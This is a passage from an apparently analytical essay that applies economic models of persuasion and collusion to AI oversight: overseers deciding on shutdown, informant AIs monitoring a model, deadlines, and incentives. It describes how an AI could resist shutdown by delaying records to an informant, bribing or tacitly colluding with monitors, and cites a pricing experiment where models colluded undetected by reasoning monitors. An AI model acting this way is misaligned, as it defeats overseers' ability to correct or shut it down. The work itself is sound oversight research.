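| First sender chose no detector | 9% | 17% |

Competition clearly helped the receivers, but 73% of the improvement came from the evidence that the second senders added. The theory predicts that the first senders would supply all of it, for fear of a reply. The first senders still chose the noisy detector most often. Their greater use of the perfect detector was not statistically significant, although the version that Wu and Ye published in 2023 lists it among the findings. When Wu and Ye left out participants who often chose no detector late in the session, and who may not have understood the game, the first senders' share of the improvement rose to half.

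The first senders had little reason to change. Against an opponent who always gave the best reply, the noisy detector would have earned them an average of 48 points a round, and the perfect detector 60. But after a noisy "red" report, second senders gave the best reply only 56% of the time, and 14% did not reply at all. At those rates, the noisy detector earns about 57 points even if receivers make no mistakes. Receivers did make mistakes, and Wu and Ye report that the two detectors ended up earning the same.

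Capable AI systems may foresee replies better than students do. But an informant that misses a few chances to respond can lose most of its deterrent effect, though the evidence it does produce remains valuable.

### When information arrives gradually

In the models so far, each party has taken a turn and revealed as much as it liked. Real investigations produce evidence gradually, and somebody has to decide when to stop. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) models a political campaign in which two opposed parties pay to inform voters, and voters keep receiving information until both parties stop paying.

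In a shutdown decision, the AI would have reason to pay for more evidence while the overseer is inclined to shut it down, and the informant while she is inclined to leave it on. Suppose the AI gives up once her probability of "unsafe" has risen to some upper limit B, and the informant gives up once it has fallen to a lower limit b. Because her beliefs must average to the prior, the investigation ends at b with probability (B − 0.3)/(B − b), and she then leaves the AI on, which is worth 1 − 5b. Her average payoffs are:

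| | AI gives up at 0.6 | AI gives up at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Informant gives up at 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Informant gives up at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Persistence by one side is worth more to the voter when the other side is persistent too, but each party tends to provide less information when its opponent provides more. Gul and Pesendorfer write in a 2010 version of their paper that a party with lower costs provides more information and its opponent provides less. Raising the lower-cost party's costs may therefore help the voters. An AI can probably produce evidence at far lower cost than a human auditor can, so limiting how much it may submit could leave the overseer better informed. A 2006 draft of the paper applies the model to courts and finds that the best burden of proof favours the advocate with higher costs. If that advocate is the auditor, the overseer would shut the AI down unless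 the AI makes its case.

In *Collective Sampling*, Zhou (2023) studies any number of senders who watch the same public evidence accumulate, lose some payoff for every moment that it does, and choose only when to stop. If all of them must agree to stop, adding senders or making their aims less aligned tends to prolong the learning. More precisely, if we compare the equilibria with the least learning, neither change can make the range of beliefs over which they continue strictly smaller.

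The receiver may still learn less than when senders choose their tests only once. A sender that wants a little more evidence has less reason to continue, because the others may then keep going past the point where it wants to stop.

The rule for stopping matters more than the number of senders. Zhou finds that if any sender can end the investigation alone, the senders learn too little even by their own standards, and learning nothing is always an equilibrium. In the running example, the informant would end the investigation at once, because the overseer shuts the AI down by default. If the overseer's prior were 0.15, the AI would end it instead. An AI should therefore not be able to close an investigation by filing a final report.

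### Deadlines and waiting periods

Zhou's senders can always continue if they are willing to pay, but an overseer often has to decide by a certain date. The calculations below are illustrations, not published results. Suppose the AI is unsafe and reveals nothing, and the informant has a 20% chance in each period of finding proof that the AI is unsafe. The informant finds proof within n periods with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so its chance of speaking in time is 49% if the decision comes at the end of period 3 and 89% if it comes at the end of period 10.

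Suppose the overseer pauses the AI while she waits, and each period of the pause takes away 2% or 5% of what a safe AI would have been worth to her.

| Decision after period | Proof found if the AI is unsafe | Worth if delay is free | Worth at 2% per period | Worth at 5% per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
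| 13 | 95% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0 |

The best wait is 13 periods at the lower cost and 9 at the higher one. Waiting only one or two periods can be worthless, because the informant's silence is then too weak as evidence to justify leaving the AI on.

The overseer could instead leave the AI running while the informant looks for proof. Suppose that in each period, before the informant has a chance to find proof, an unsafe AI does damage with probability 0.1. The damage then comes before the proof in about 36% of unsafe cases, and the arrangement has an expected value of about 0.27. That is better than the best pause if each period of delay reduces value by 5%, but much worse if it reduces value by 2%.

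A waiting period makes most sense before an irreversible step, such as deleting a model's weights or releasing them to the public. The overseer can pause the AI on suspicion without waiting, since she can end the pause if the evidence turns out to favor the AI.

An AI that can influence the date would prefer the decision to come as soon as the informant's silence is reassuring enough for it to be left running, which here is after period 3. It would then run in 85% of cases, compared with 73% if the decision came after period 10.

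The AI can get the same result without moving the decision date if the informant needs the AI's records to begin. With a decision due after period 10, the AI could hand over the records at the end of period 7. The informant would then have three periods left, and the overseer's payoff would fall from 0.57 to 0.09 before any deduction for delay. If the overseer did not know that the AI had handed over the records late, the AI could wait until the last moment, and she would leave every AI on, for an average payoff of −0.5.

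She can prevent this by starting the clock only when the informant confirms it has the complete records, and keeping the AI paused until the clock runs out. Any delay in handing over the records then prolongs the AI's pause.

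## How much may the informant's interests overlap with the AI's?

A developer will rarely find an informant that wants every AI shut down. The informant may come from the same company as the AI and have a stake in keeping the AI running, or it may be a copy of the AI that places some value on the AI's survival. Such an informant may still care about safety, so the overseer needs to know how much sympathy for the AI she can tolerate.

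Let the informant put weight L on the AI's wish to run and weight 1 − L on the overseer's payoff. As before, running is worth 1 to the AI whatever its state. To the informant, the possible outcomes are worth:

- running a safe AI: L + (1 − L) = 1
- running an unsafe AI: L − 4(1 − L) = 5L − 4
- shutdown: 0

If L is below 0.8, then 5L − 4 is negative, and the informant wants what the overseer wants in both states. The informant gets an average of 0.7 by revealing everything, and no other outcome gives it as much. Every equilibrium therefore gives the overseer her 0.7, whatever the AI does. This argument assumes that revealing the state does not itself reduce the informant's payoff, but it does not require the informant to match the AI's random errors.

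If L is above 0.8, the informant would leave the AI running even if it knew the AI was unsafe. When the informant and the AI can run the same tests, the AI's preferred committed rule becomes an equilibrium, and the overseer's payoff can fall from 0.7 to 0.

The informant's incentive to speak becomes weak well before L reaches 0.8. At L = 0.79, exposing all the unsafe AIs that the AI's preferred rule lets through would raise the informant's average payoff by only about 0.009, which almost any inconvenience could outweigh.

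The 0.8 limit on L also depends on the stakes. If the overseer loses H by running an unsafe AI, the limit is H/(1 + H), which is 0.5 when H is 1 and 0.99 when H is 99. An informant can therefore sympathise more with the AI when the possible harm is greater, but only if it recognises how large the harm is. An informant that estimates H at 1 when it is really 4 will start protecting unsafe AIs at L = 0.5 instead of 0.8.

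### What shrinks the margin

If the informant loses k by reporting an unsafe AI, it reports only when 4 − 5L is greater than k. A loss of 0.5 lowers the limit on L from 0.8 to 0.7. Without that loss, an expected penalty of 0.5 for concealment raises the limit from 0.8 to 0.9. Kartik and colleagues give a real example of such a penalty. In 2015 the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

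As described earlier, these costs affect how informants respond to one another. Kartik and colleagues also find that the direction of each effect is the same whether the informants' biases are alike or opposed.

Investigation costs shrink the margin faster. The informant now investigates only if q(4 − 5L), rather than 4q, exceeds the cost c, where q is the overseer's probability of "unsafe" after the AI's report. The AI can therefore hide unsafe cases until q reaches c/(4 − 5L) or the overseer's limit of 0.2, whichever is lower. It can use its preferred rule once L reaches 0.8 − c, which is 0.4 for the earlier value c = 0.4.

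When the informant can produce only weak evidence that leaves the probability at q, it wants shutdown only if q is above 0.2/(1 − L). At L = 0.5, it will withhold any evidence that puts the probability between 0.2 and 0.4, although the overseer would shut the AI down if she saw it.

| Weight on the AI's wish (L) | Informant wants shutdown if q is above | Worth to the overseer, free and conclusive tests | Worth to the overseer, investigation costs 0.4 |
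|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.9 | never | as little as 0 | 0 |

A monitor that must put effort into finding evidence, and usually finds only hints, is closer to the second and fourth columns than to the third. For such a monitor, even a small overlap between its interests and the AI's reduces what the overseer learns.

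### When several biases average out

An overseer who cannot find an informant with a small enough L might use several informants whose biases cancel. This idea is behind the main theorem of Collina and colleagues. They study a user who chooses an action with advice from several AIs. Each AI has its own payoff, which depends on the user's action and the state. The AIs all see the same facts, and the user may know other facts.

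In the game, each AI first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how it will respond at each point in a conversation. The user sees these rules and chooses how to question the AIs. A case then arises, and she talks to each AI privately for a fixed number of rounds before acting.

Collina and colleagues assume *approximate market alignment*, meaning that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state y

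| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε,

where Uᵢ is the payoff of AI number i and u is the user's. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Every AI wants patients to recover but also favours its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, the favouritism cancels in the average and ε is 0, even though the doctor could not trust any of the AIs alone.

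Under Theorem 1, the user's utility in every equilibrium is at least what she would get with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε. The theorem also requires that if any one AI switched to the rule a perfectly aligned AI would use, the user would make the same decisions regardless of which AI switched. This holds when a perfectly aligned AI could teach her the best action, since she would then take that action whichever AI taught her.

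To prove this, let V be the user's average payoff in some equilibrium and V* her payoff with a perfectly aligned AI. Suppose one of the AIs switches to the perfectly aligned rule. The user could ignore the others, so she now gets at least V*.

In equilibrium no AI gains from this switch. Each AI's payoff after switching is therefore no higher than its equilibrium payoff, and the same is true of the weighted average of their payoffs, because every switch leads to the same decisions. That average tracks the user's own payoff, less the constant, to within ε. After the switch it is at least V* − c − ε, and in equilibrium it is at most V − c + ε. So

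V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, and therefore V ≥ V* − 2ε.

If the user were losing more than 2ε, at least one of the AIs would gain by telling her everything. She does not need to know the weights or which AI would gain.

The AIs have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence attorney, where the attorneys' payoffs add up to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each attorney chooses a disclosure rule as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default, and the defence attorney groups half of the guilty with the innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of the 2 that the theorem guarantees in equilibrium. A developer who trains an AI and its monitor separately, and never lets either adapt to the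 other, may be in this position.

### Users who make mistakes, and users who pick one AI

Theorem 1 assumes a user who questions the AIs perfectly and always takes the best action. Collina and colleagues also consider a user who reports her honest estimate of each action's value in every round, then chooses better actions more often but not always the best one. With two actions, she is the same kind of error-prone human as in the off-switch game. A perfectly aligned AI now only has to help her estimate the value of each action approximately.

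Her loss, compared with having all the information, then has three parts. The first is the same 2ε. The second is at most log(number of actions)/λ, where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. The third comes from errors in her estimates and shrinks as the conversation gets longer. To bound it, Collina and colleagues assume that her information and the AIs' are substitutes, meaning each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

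The bound on estimation errors is very loose. With two actions and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's formula gives about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to get the error in her estimates below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The third version is simpler and probably more useful to an overseer. The user tries out all the AIs, then deals only with the one that promises her the highest average payoff. The others still care about what she does. Theorem 6 gives the same guarantee, V* − 2ε, with no assumption about what anyone knows. If the user were losing more than 2ε, any AI could get itself chosen by offering the perfectly aligned rule, and at least one would prefer that to the status quo. The earlier result on receivers who listen to one expert needed each expert to have some chance of sharing the receiver's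 aims, but this one only needs the average of the AIs' aims to match the user's.

### Do real models' preferences average out?

Collina and colleagues tested the alignment condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 of them using a prompt about everyday moral intuition, and treated these scores as the human's preferences. They had GPT-4.1 rephrase the prompt 100 times, and treated the scores from each version as the preferences of a slightly misaligned AI. For the film ratings in MovieLens, they compared 100 similar AI versions with the average ratings of real viewers.

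With all 100 versions, the best combination of AI scores with non-negative weights had a mean squared error against the human scores about 52% lower than that of the best single version on ETHICS, and about 75% lower on MovieLens. When the weights had to add up to 1, the reductions were 52% and 71%. The best combinations used, on average, only about 18 of the versions on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. A plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single version. That does not count against the theorem, which requires suitable weights to exist but does not require the user to apply them.

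Rephrasings of one prompt are not very diverse, so a repeat of the test used versions of six distinct characters for each dataset, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of different film genres. The results were similar. The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains American opinion-poll questions answered by people and by nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents in each of the four reported topic groups, the best non-negative combination of models consistently came closer to the person's answers than the best single model.

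They also computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one AI, using small tables of payoffs, two invented and one drawn from MovieLens, with up to five or six AIs. The user usually did better than the theorem's bound, matched it in a few cases, and never did worse. Adding a second AI helped her significantly in most cases.

This is fair evidence that diverse models can bracket a person's tastes, but it only partly applies to shutdown. The dataset experiments measure average error, whereas ε in the theorem is the largest error over all actions and states. A combination of models could therefore fit almost every case and still be badly wrong about running an unsafe AI.

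A bias that all the models share is harder to fix. If every AI gets the same bonus s from staying on, every average of their payoffs includes that bonus too. The smallest possible ε is then s/2, and the guaranteed loss is as large as s. More models help only with errors that differ between them. Collina and colleagues prove that if the AIs' errors are independent and average to zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the condition holds once the number of AIs exceeds

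ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²).

In the shutdown example, information can add at most 0.7 to the overseer's payoff. Her payoffs range from −4 to 1, so this gain becomes 0.14 when they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. She is guaranteed some of that gain only if ε is below 0.07, which by the formula requires 518 AIs for 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, since the formula allows for the worst case.

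### The theorem applied to shutdown

The theorem gives no useful guarantee when the AI always wants to run and the informant always wants shutdown. Neither payoff depends on whether the AI is safe, so no weighted average of the two does. The overseer's payoff from running the AI differs by 5 between the two states, so ε is at least 2.5, and a guarantee that she loses no more than 5 is uninformative. Yet disclosure is full in this case, as Ravindran and Cui proved for zero-sum senders with two states. Market alignment is therefore not necessary for a good outcome, though it is sufficient.

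The theorem's guarantee is also conservative for the informant with mixed interests. Collina and colleagues note that Theorem 1 holds even if the weights don't add up to 1, so the informant's payoff can be divided by 1 − L. This gives the overseer's payoff plus a bonus of L/(1 − L) whenever the AI runs. The best choice of constant makes 2ε equal to L/(1 − L), so the theorem guarantees the overseer 0.7 − L/(1 − L). The guarantee is 0.45 at L = 0.2 and disappears at about L = 0.41, although the direct calculation gave her 0.7 up to L = 0.8.

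The theorem is most useful when L is above 0.8. Add an informant that gets 1 from shutdown and 0 from running. The mixed informant's payoff plus L times the shutdown-seeker's payoff comes to

(1 − L) × overseer's payoff + L.

This is the overseer's payoff apart from the scale and a constant, so ε is 0 for any L below 1. The overseer gets 0.7 in every equilibrium, even if the mixed informant puts 95% of its weight on the AI's wish to run.

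The shutdown-seeker can reveal everything, so in equilibrium the AI runs at most 70% of the time. The mixed informant can also reveal everything, which would give it 0.7, so it must get at least that much in equilibrium. Because of the 70% cap, the AI's wish contributes at most 0.7L to the mixed informant's payoff. The rest has to come from the overseer's payoff, which must therefore be 0.7.

In the two-state example, the shutdown-seeker and the AI would have revealed the truth without the mixed informant. But opposite biases cancel out with any number of states, including cases where many different faults call for the same decision. An informant that knows when an AI is worth running, even one strongly biased in the AI's favour, becomes useful once another informant has the opposite bias.

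Overlap still increases the errors when the overseer is fallible. In the version of the theorem for users who make mistakes, the approximation errors grow in proportion to the sum of the weights in the combination. That sum is (1 + L)/(1 − L), which is 3 at L = 0.5 and 19 at L = 0.9.

Gentzkow and Kamenica have a related result for two senders with payoffs f + bg and f − bg, where f is what they agree about and g is what divides them. If all senders can run the same tests and the environment is Blackwell-connected, a larger b never makes the least informative equilibria less informative. When f is the overseer's payoff and g is the AI's wish to run, the two biases cancel for any b, so a pair of informants with strong but opposite biases can be as good as a pair with mild ones. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that if the senders can run different tests, more disagreement can make the least informative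 equilibria less informative.

### When two informants with the same agenda do better

*Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2011) seems to contradict much of this. It studies a judge who hears from experts who cannot lie but can pretend to know nothing. The judge may do best with experts who share the same extreme agenda, and can be worse off when an expert becomes more likely to be informed.

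*On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) explains when this happens. Our own numerical example shows the trade-off. An overseer must choose what share of computing time to give an AI, from 0 to 1, and every share is equally likely to be right. Each of two informants independently has a 50% chance of knowing the right share.

If one informant wants the share as low as possible and the other wants it as high as possible, the overseer chooses 0.5 when she hears nothing. The first informant reveals right answers below 0.5 and the second reveals those above it, so she learns the right answer half the time, whatever it is. The average squared error is about 0.042.

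Suppose now that both informants want a low share. If they are silent, the overseer suspects they are hiding a high number and chooses 2/3. Both will then reveal any right answer below 2/3 that they know, so she learns such answers 75% of the time. She never learns answers above 2/3, but her guess is already fairly close to them. The average squared error falls to about 0.037.

Like-minded informants have an advantage because they provide two chances to find the same evidence, but this advantage disappears if they tend to know the same things. When the informants are always informed or ignorant together, the error with two like-minded informants rises to 0.057, while the error with an opposed pair stays at 0.042. The two arrangements tie when both informants are ignorant in about 30% of cases, compared with 25% under independence. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that such a threshold always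 exists, with opposed informants better when the correlation between what the two know is above it and like-minded informants better when it is below.

They prove that when the evidence is independent, like-minded experts are best if extreme states are not too common and the loss from an error does not rise too steeply with its size. The second condition matters for AI because an overseer who fears a catastrophe more than a string of small mistakes is closer to one of their examples, in which the loss grows exponentially with the square of the error. In that example the opposed pair does slightly better, with an expected loss of 1.06 against 1.07 for the like-minded pair.

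The pattern also appears in the yes-or-no shutdown decision. Let each of two informants hold conclusive evidence of the state half the time and show it only when it helps its own side:

| What the two informants want | Worth to the overseer, independent evidence | Worth to the overseer, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both want shutdown | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| One wants shutdown, one wants running | 0.35 | 0.35 |
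| Both want running | 0.53 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the informants can be the AI and a second informant that shares its aim completely. They do better than an opposed pair because a safe AI has two chances to prove its safety. But this advantage depends on proof of safety, which an AI can seldom provide.

The first row applies when danger is the only thing anyone can prove. If two monitors both look for misconduct, the second is valuable when it searches different places from the first, but adds almost nothing when it reads the same transcript. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that the decision-maker does best with like-minded experts whose knowledge overlaps as little as possible. An overseer could aim for this by giving each monitor its own set of logs.

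Gentzkow and Kamenica reach a different conclusion because, in their model, each sender can produce any evidence the others can and never fails to find any. The model with uncertain evidence is the better guide for a monitor that may find nothing.

### Like-minded senders with independent tests

Even senders who commit to tests in advance and all want the same decision may reveal more together than one would alone. *Benefits from non-competing persuaders* (Wu, 2017) gives the example of a patient who will have surgery only if the probability that her condition is severe is at least 0.8. That probability is initially 0.5, and every doctor wants her to have surgery whether or not her condition is severe. A single doctor designs a test that is worth nothing to her, just as the AI's preferred rule was worth nothing to the overseer.

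Two doctors whose tests err independently may get conflicting results. Each doctor wants the patient to choose surgery even if the other's test is negative. She will do that only if a single positive result is convincing, so each doctor has a reason to keep false positives rare. In one equilibrium, the tests detect 99.6% of severe cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others.

The same thing can happen when an AI and an informant both want the AI to run. These are three equilibria of the running example, calculated for independent tests:

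| Each test reports "fine" for | Overseer runs the AI after | AI runs | AI runs and is unsafe | Worth to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all safe AIs, 76% of unsafe ones | two "fine" reports | 87.5% | 17.5% | 0 |
| 90% of safe AIs, 5.6% of unsafe ones | at least one "fine" report | 72.5% | 3.2% | 0.56 |
| 99% of safe AIs, 0.6% of unsafe ones | at least one "fine" report | 70.3% | 0.3% | 0.69 |

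The overseer would much prefer the last equilibrium, but she has no obvious way to make the AI and the informant settle on it. They would both prefer the first, where the AI runs far more often. The doctors in Jiemai Wu's example have the same preference when they can test the patient's condition directly.

Their preference can change when the tests are noisy. In another version of the example, three doctors can test only blood samples that match the patient's true condition 85% of the time. The informative equilibrium then gives each doctor 0.514, compared with 0.497 in the uninformative one, and raises the patient's payoff from 0.90 to 0.96. Negative results are now so common that the doctors gain from a patient who will overlook one. Jiemai Wu shows that this holds more generally if the samples are noisy enough or the decision-maker is hard enough to convince. A very cautious overseer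 with imperfect tests might therefore get useful evidence even from informants wholly on the AI's side.

The benefit depends on the senders being unable to correlate their errors perfectly. If they can choose tests with any correlation they like, they can ensure their results never conflict, and two like-minded senders then have no more reason to inform the decision-maker than one.

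## How could the AI and its informant collude, and what would stop them?

An informant that sympathises with the AI may still report it. Without a deal between them, an informant that puts weight L on the AI's wish to run exposes every unsafe AI as long as L is below 0.8. But the AI can offer the informant something in return for silence. The two collude if they maximise their combined payoff and the AI makes up for whatever the informant loses. The informant may then hide a danger that it would otherwise have revealed.

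If an unsafe AI keeps running, it gets 1 and the informant gets 5L − 4, for a total of 5L − 3. Shutdown gives them 0, so together they gain by hiding the danger when L is above 0.6. At L = 0.7, the informant loses 0.5 by staying silent and the AI gains 1, so any payment from the AI to the informant between those amounts leaves both better off.

The developer can prevent this deal by paying the informant a reward R for each exposure that investigators confirm. At L = 0.7, the informant then loses 0.5 + R by staying silent. If R is above 0.5, the AI would have to pay more for that silence than it is willing to.

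| Weight on the AI's wish (L) | Informant's loss from silence | Pair's gain from silence | Reward that prevents a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | none needed |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | none needed |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | above 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.5 | above 1.5 |

These figures extend the running example and are not from a paper. They assume that the AI would pay at most 1 to avoid shutdown. If it would pay 2, the pair gains from silence at any L above 0.4. If it would pay more than 4, it can bribe even an informant that wants exactly what the overseer wants.

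If the AI and the informant can't make deals, an informant fully opposed to the AI may be no safer than one that only weakly prefers shutdown, because even a weak preference is enough for competition to bring out the facts. Once they can make deals, however, the AI needs to offer little to win over an informant whose preference is weak.

The overseer can tolerate some collusion. Suppose the AI and the informant make a deal in a share c of cases, and each deal hides the AI if it is unsafe. In the remaining cases, the informant reveals the state. If the overseer trusts the informant, her payoff is 0.7 − 1.2c, which falls to 0 when c is about 58% and to −0.5 when there is always a deal.

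Collusion can also leave an overseer better informed. The two AIs that stayed silent about themselves while competing for work could agree to both report on themselves. A joint venture between the two drug companies could help consumers in the same way.

### What a deal needs

Economists have studied such deals between supervisors and the people they supervise. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. The owner cannot base anyone's pay on the true quality. If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret payments, paying the engineer a fixed wage is enough to get an honest report, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If they can make secret payments, the engineer reports few faults whatever the sample shows, and the two share the proceeds. The owner then learns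 nothing and might as well not hire an engineer.

The result is so stark because nothing tests the engineer's reports. Tirole notes that a supervisor can still be worth hiring if the owner observes something related to quality and ties the supervisor's pay to it. A reward for confirmed exposures uses the same idea.

To collude, the parties need something to offer, a way to enforce the deal and a shared view of what they are hiding. Tirole argues that what they offer is rarely money, because money leaves evidence. For example, workers reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent.

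Two AI systems that take turns reviewing each other's work could similarly exchange lenient reviews. An informant could also have reason to help an AI stay on if the AI would then pursue a goal they share. A model disposed to keep other AIs running would need no favour in return, and experiments on "peer preservation" test for this disposition.

Favours usually transfer value less efficiently than money. If the AI gives up 1 unit of value to do a favour worth only 0.5 to the informant, the pair gains from a deal only when L is above 0.7, compared with 0.6 if no value is lost in the transfer.

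Enforcing the deal is harder, because no court will uphold an agreement to deceive the overseer, and the AI has little reason to honour its side once the informant has kept quiet. Tirole emphasises repeated dealings as a way to sustain such agreements. The supervised party also knows what it did, so it can tell whether the supervisor covered for it, whereas the employer may need a very long time to judge the supervisor's loyalty.

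Suppose the same AI and informant meet in many shutdown decisions, and L is 0.7. The AI pays the informant after each silence, and if it ever fails to pay, the informant never covers for it again. The AI will pay as promised only if the probability that they meet again is at least as large as the payment. Since the informant's price is 0.5, the deal needs at least a 50% chance of another meeting. A reward of 0.3 for confirmed exposures raises the price to 0.8 and the required chance to 80%, so even a reward too small to prevent a deal makes it harder to sustain.

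The AI and its informant may fail to agree on a payment unless they share a view of the facts and of each other's interests. Laffont and Martimort (1997) analyse collusion between agents who each have private information. For example, suppose the informant's L is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.75, and the AI doesn't know which. The informant accepts no less than 0.75 if L is 0.65, and no less than 0.25 if L is 0.75. An offer of 0.75 always succeeds and leaves the AI with 0.25. An offer of 0.25 succeeds half the time and leaves the AI with 0.75 when it does, for an average of 0.375. The AI therefore makes the low offer, and the informant exposes it half the time, although a deal would have benefited both sides.

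Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) show in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* that a supervisor whose reports nobody can verify is still valuable if the supervisor and the supervised party collude under asymmetric information. Two copies of one model probably know each other's inclinations far better than two people do, so an overseer who uses a copy as the informant loses much of the protection that this asymmetry provides.

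The AI may also pay the informant not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the employer can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. The running example suggests why. At L = 0.7, an informant that looks for danger finds it in 30% of cases, so a search cost of k raises the necessary reward from 0.5 to 0.5 + k/0.3. A cost of 0.06 raises the reward to 0.7, while a cost close to 0 leaves it almost unchanged.

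### Collusion without an agreement

The AI and the informant may not need a deal to collude if the game has several equilibria. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that when one equilibrium is more informative than another and the senders' tests are flexible enough, no sender prefers the more informative one. The AI and the informant, as the senders, therefore share an interest in settling on the less informative one.

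At L = 0.9, for example, full disclosure and the AI's preferred committed rule are both equilibria if the AI and the informant can run the same tests. The rule gives the AI 0.875 instead of 0.7, and the informant about 0.79 instead of 0.7. Each only has to expect the other to follow the rule. When L is between 0.6 and 0.8, a single shutdown decision has no such equilibrium, so the AI has to pay the informant to collude. Over many decisions, though, each may learn, without discussing it, that the other responds to leniency by being lenient too.

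Pricing experiments show that reasoning models can reach this kind of understanding. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. Full competition would have led to a price of $1.47, and perfect collusion to about $1.93. Told only to maximise profit, the models charged $1.67 on average and earned 44% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion.

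| What the models were told or faced | Share of the collusive gain |
|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 44% |
| The same, and someone will monitor your behaviour | 28% |
| The same, and someone will monitor your thoughts | 44% |
| The same, and someone will monitor both | 28% |
| Fines set by another copy acting as a warden | 39% |

The margins of error are between 14 and 23 percentage points, so even the fall to 28% is uncertain. Instructions to avoid collusion raised the average price to $1.90, but profits fell because the models priced badly. GPT-5.4 responded better to these instructions, which suggests that the small model's limited ability was part of the problem.

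Reading the models' written reasoning did little to reveal collusion. The experimenters could move the model from almost perfect competition to 78% of the collusive gain by adjusting its internal activity. Throughout, another model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34%. Judgments from a panel of seven models did not track the change either. Adjusting internal activity was also by far the most effective remedy in the study, and could reduce the collusive gain to about 1%.

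Tacit collusion is easy in price-setting because each firm sees its rival's price after every round and can respond. An AI, however, may never find out what its informant saw or reported. The experiment is therefore better evidence that warnings and fines can fail than that an AI and its informant will collude.

### Would many capable AIs collude?

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easier when the parties are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and can observe what the others do. It is also easier when they all know that these conditions hold, and when the plan can survive a few defections.

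Developers can arrange the opposite conditions, and Drexler points out that they often have other reasons to do so. Using several different critics improves answers, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results. Each system also needs only the information relevant to its own task. Under these conditions, a single critic that refuses to collude may be enough to expose a deception.

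In the running example, suppose any one of several informants with L = 0.7 could expose the AI. To keep them all silent, the AI has to pay each of them 0.5, but it gains only 1 by staying on, so it cannot afford three. At L = 0.79, each informant's price is only 0.05, so the AI can afford to silence as many as 20. Above 0.8, the informants want to protect the AI even without payment, so adding more of the same kind doesn't help.

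Adding informants also helps less when they think alike. If each of ten informants independently has a 10% chance of refusing a deal, the chance that at least one refuses is about 65%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, that chance is 10%.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses an opposing view held by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, many equally powerful AIs with different goals may cooperate so closely that they act as one. They could keep one another in check and still treat humans as an unchecked government would.

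*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* suggests that highly capable AIs could coordinate without communicating. Some ways of reasoning are better than others, so such AIs would independently arrive at the same ones, and each could predict the others by examining its own conclusions. If so, keeping the AI and its informant apart would do little to prevent collusion.

But to collude, an AI also has to know that the others exist, what they want and what they stand to gain, as well as how they reason. Drexler's design withholds much of this. An informant that receives one log, with no history and no indication of who else will read it, has little to base a deal on. Yudkowsky's side can reply that a sufficiently capable AI would infer what the developer withheld, and nobody can test that yet.

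Drexler's argument is strongest for a large group of varied, narrow systems. It is much less reassuring about the cheapest arrangement, in which one general model does the work and another from the same developer watches it for months. Such a pair meets most of the conditions Drexler lists as favourable to collusion.

### Making deals harder

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects the methods that regulators use against human cartels and proposes counterparts for AI agents. One method is leniency for the first party to confess, which gives each party reason to fear that the other will confess first. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

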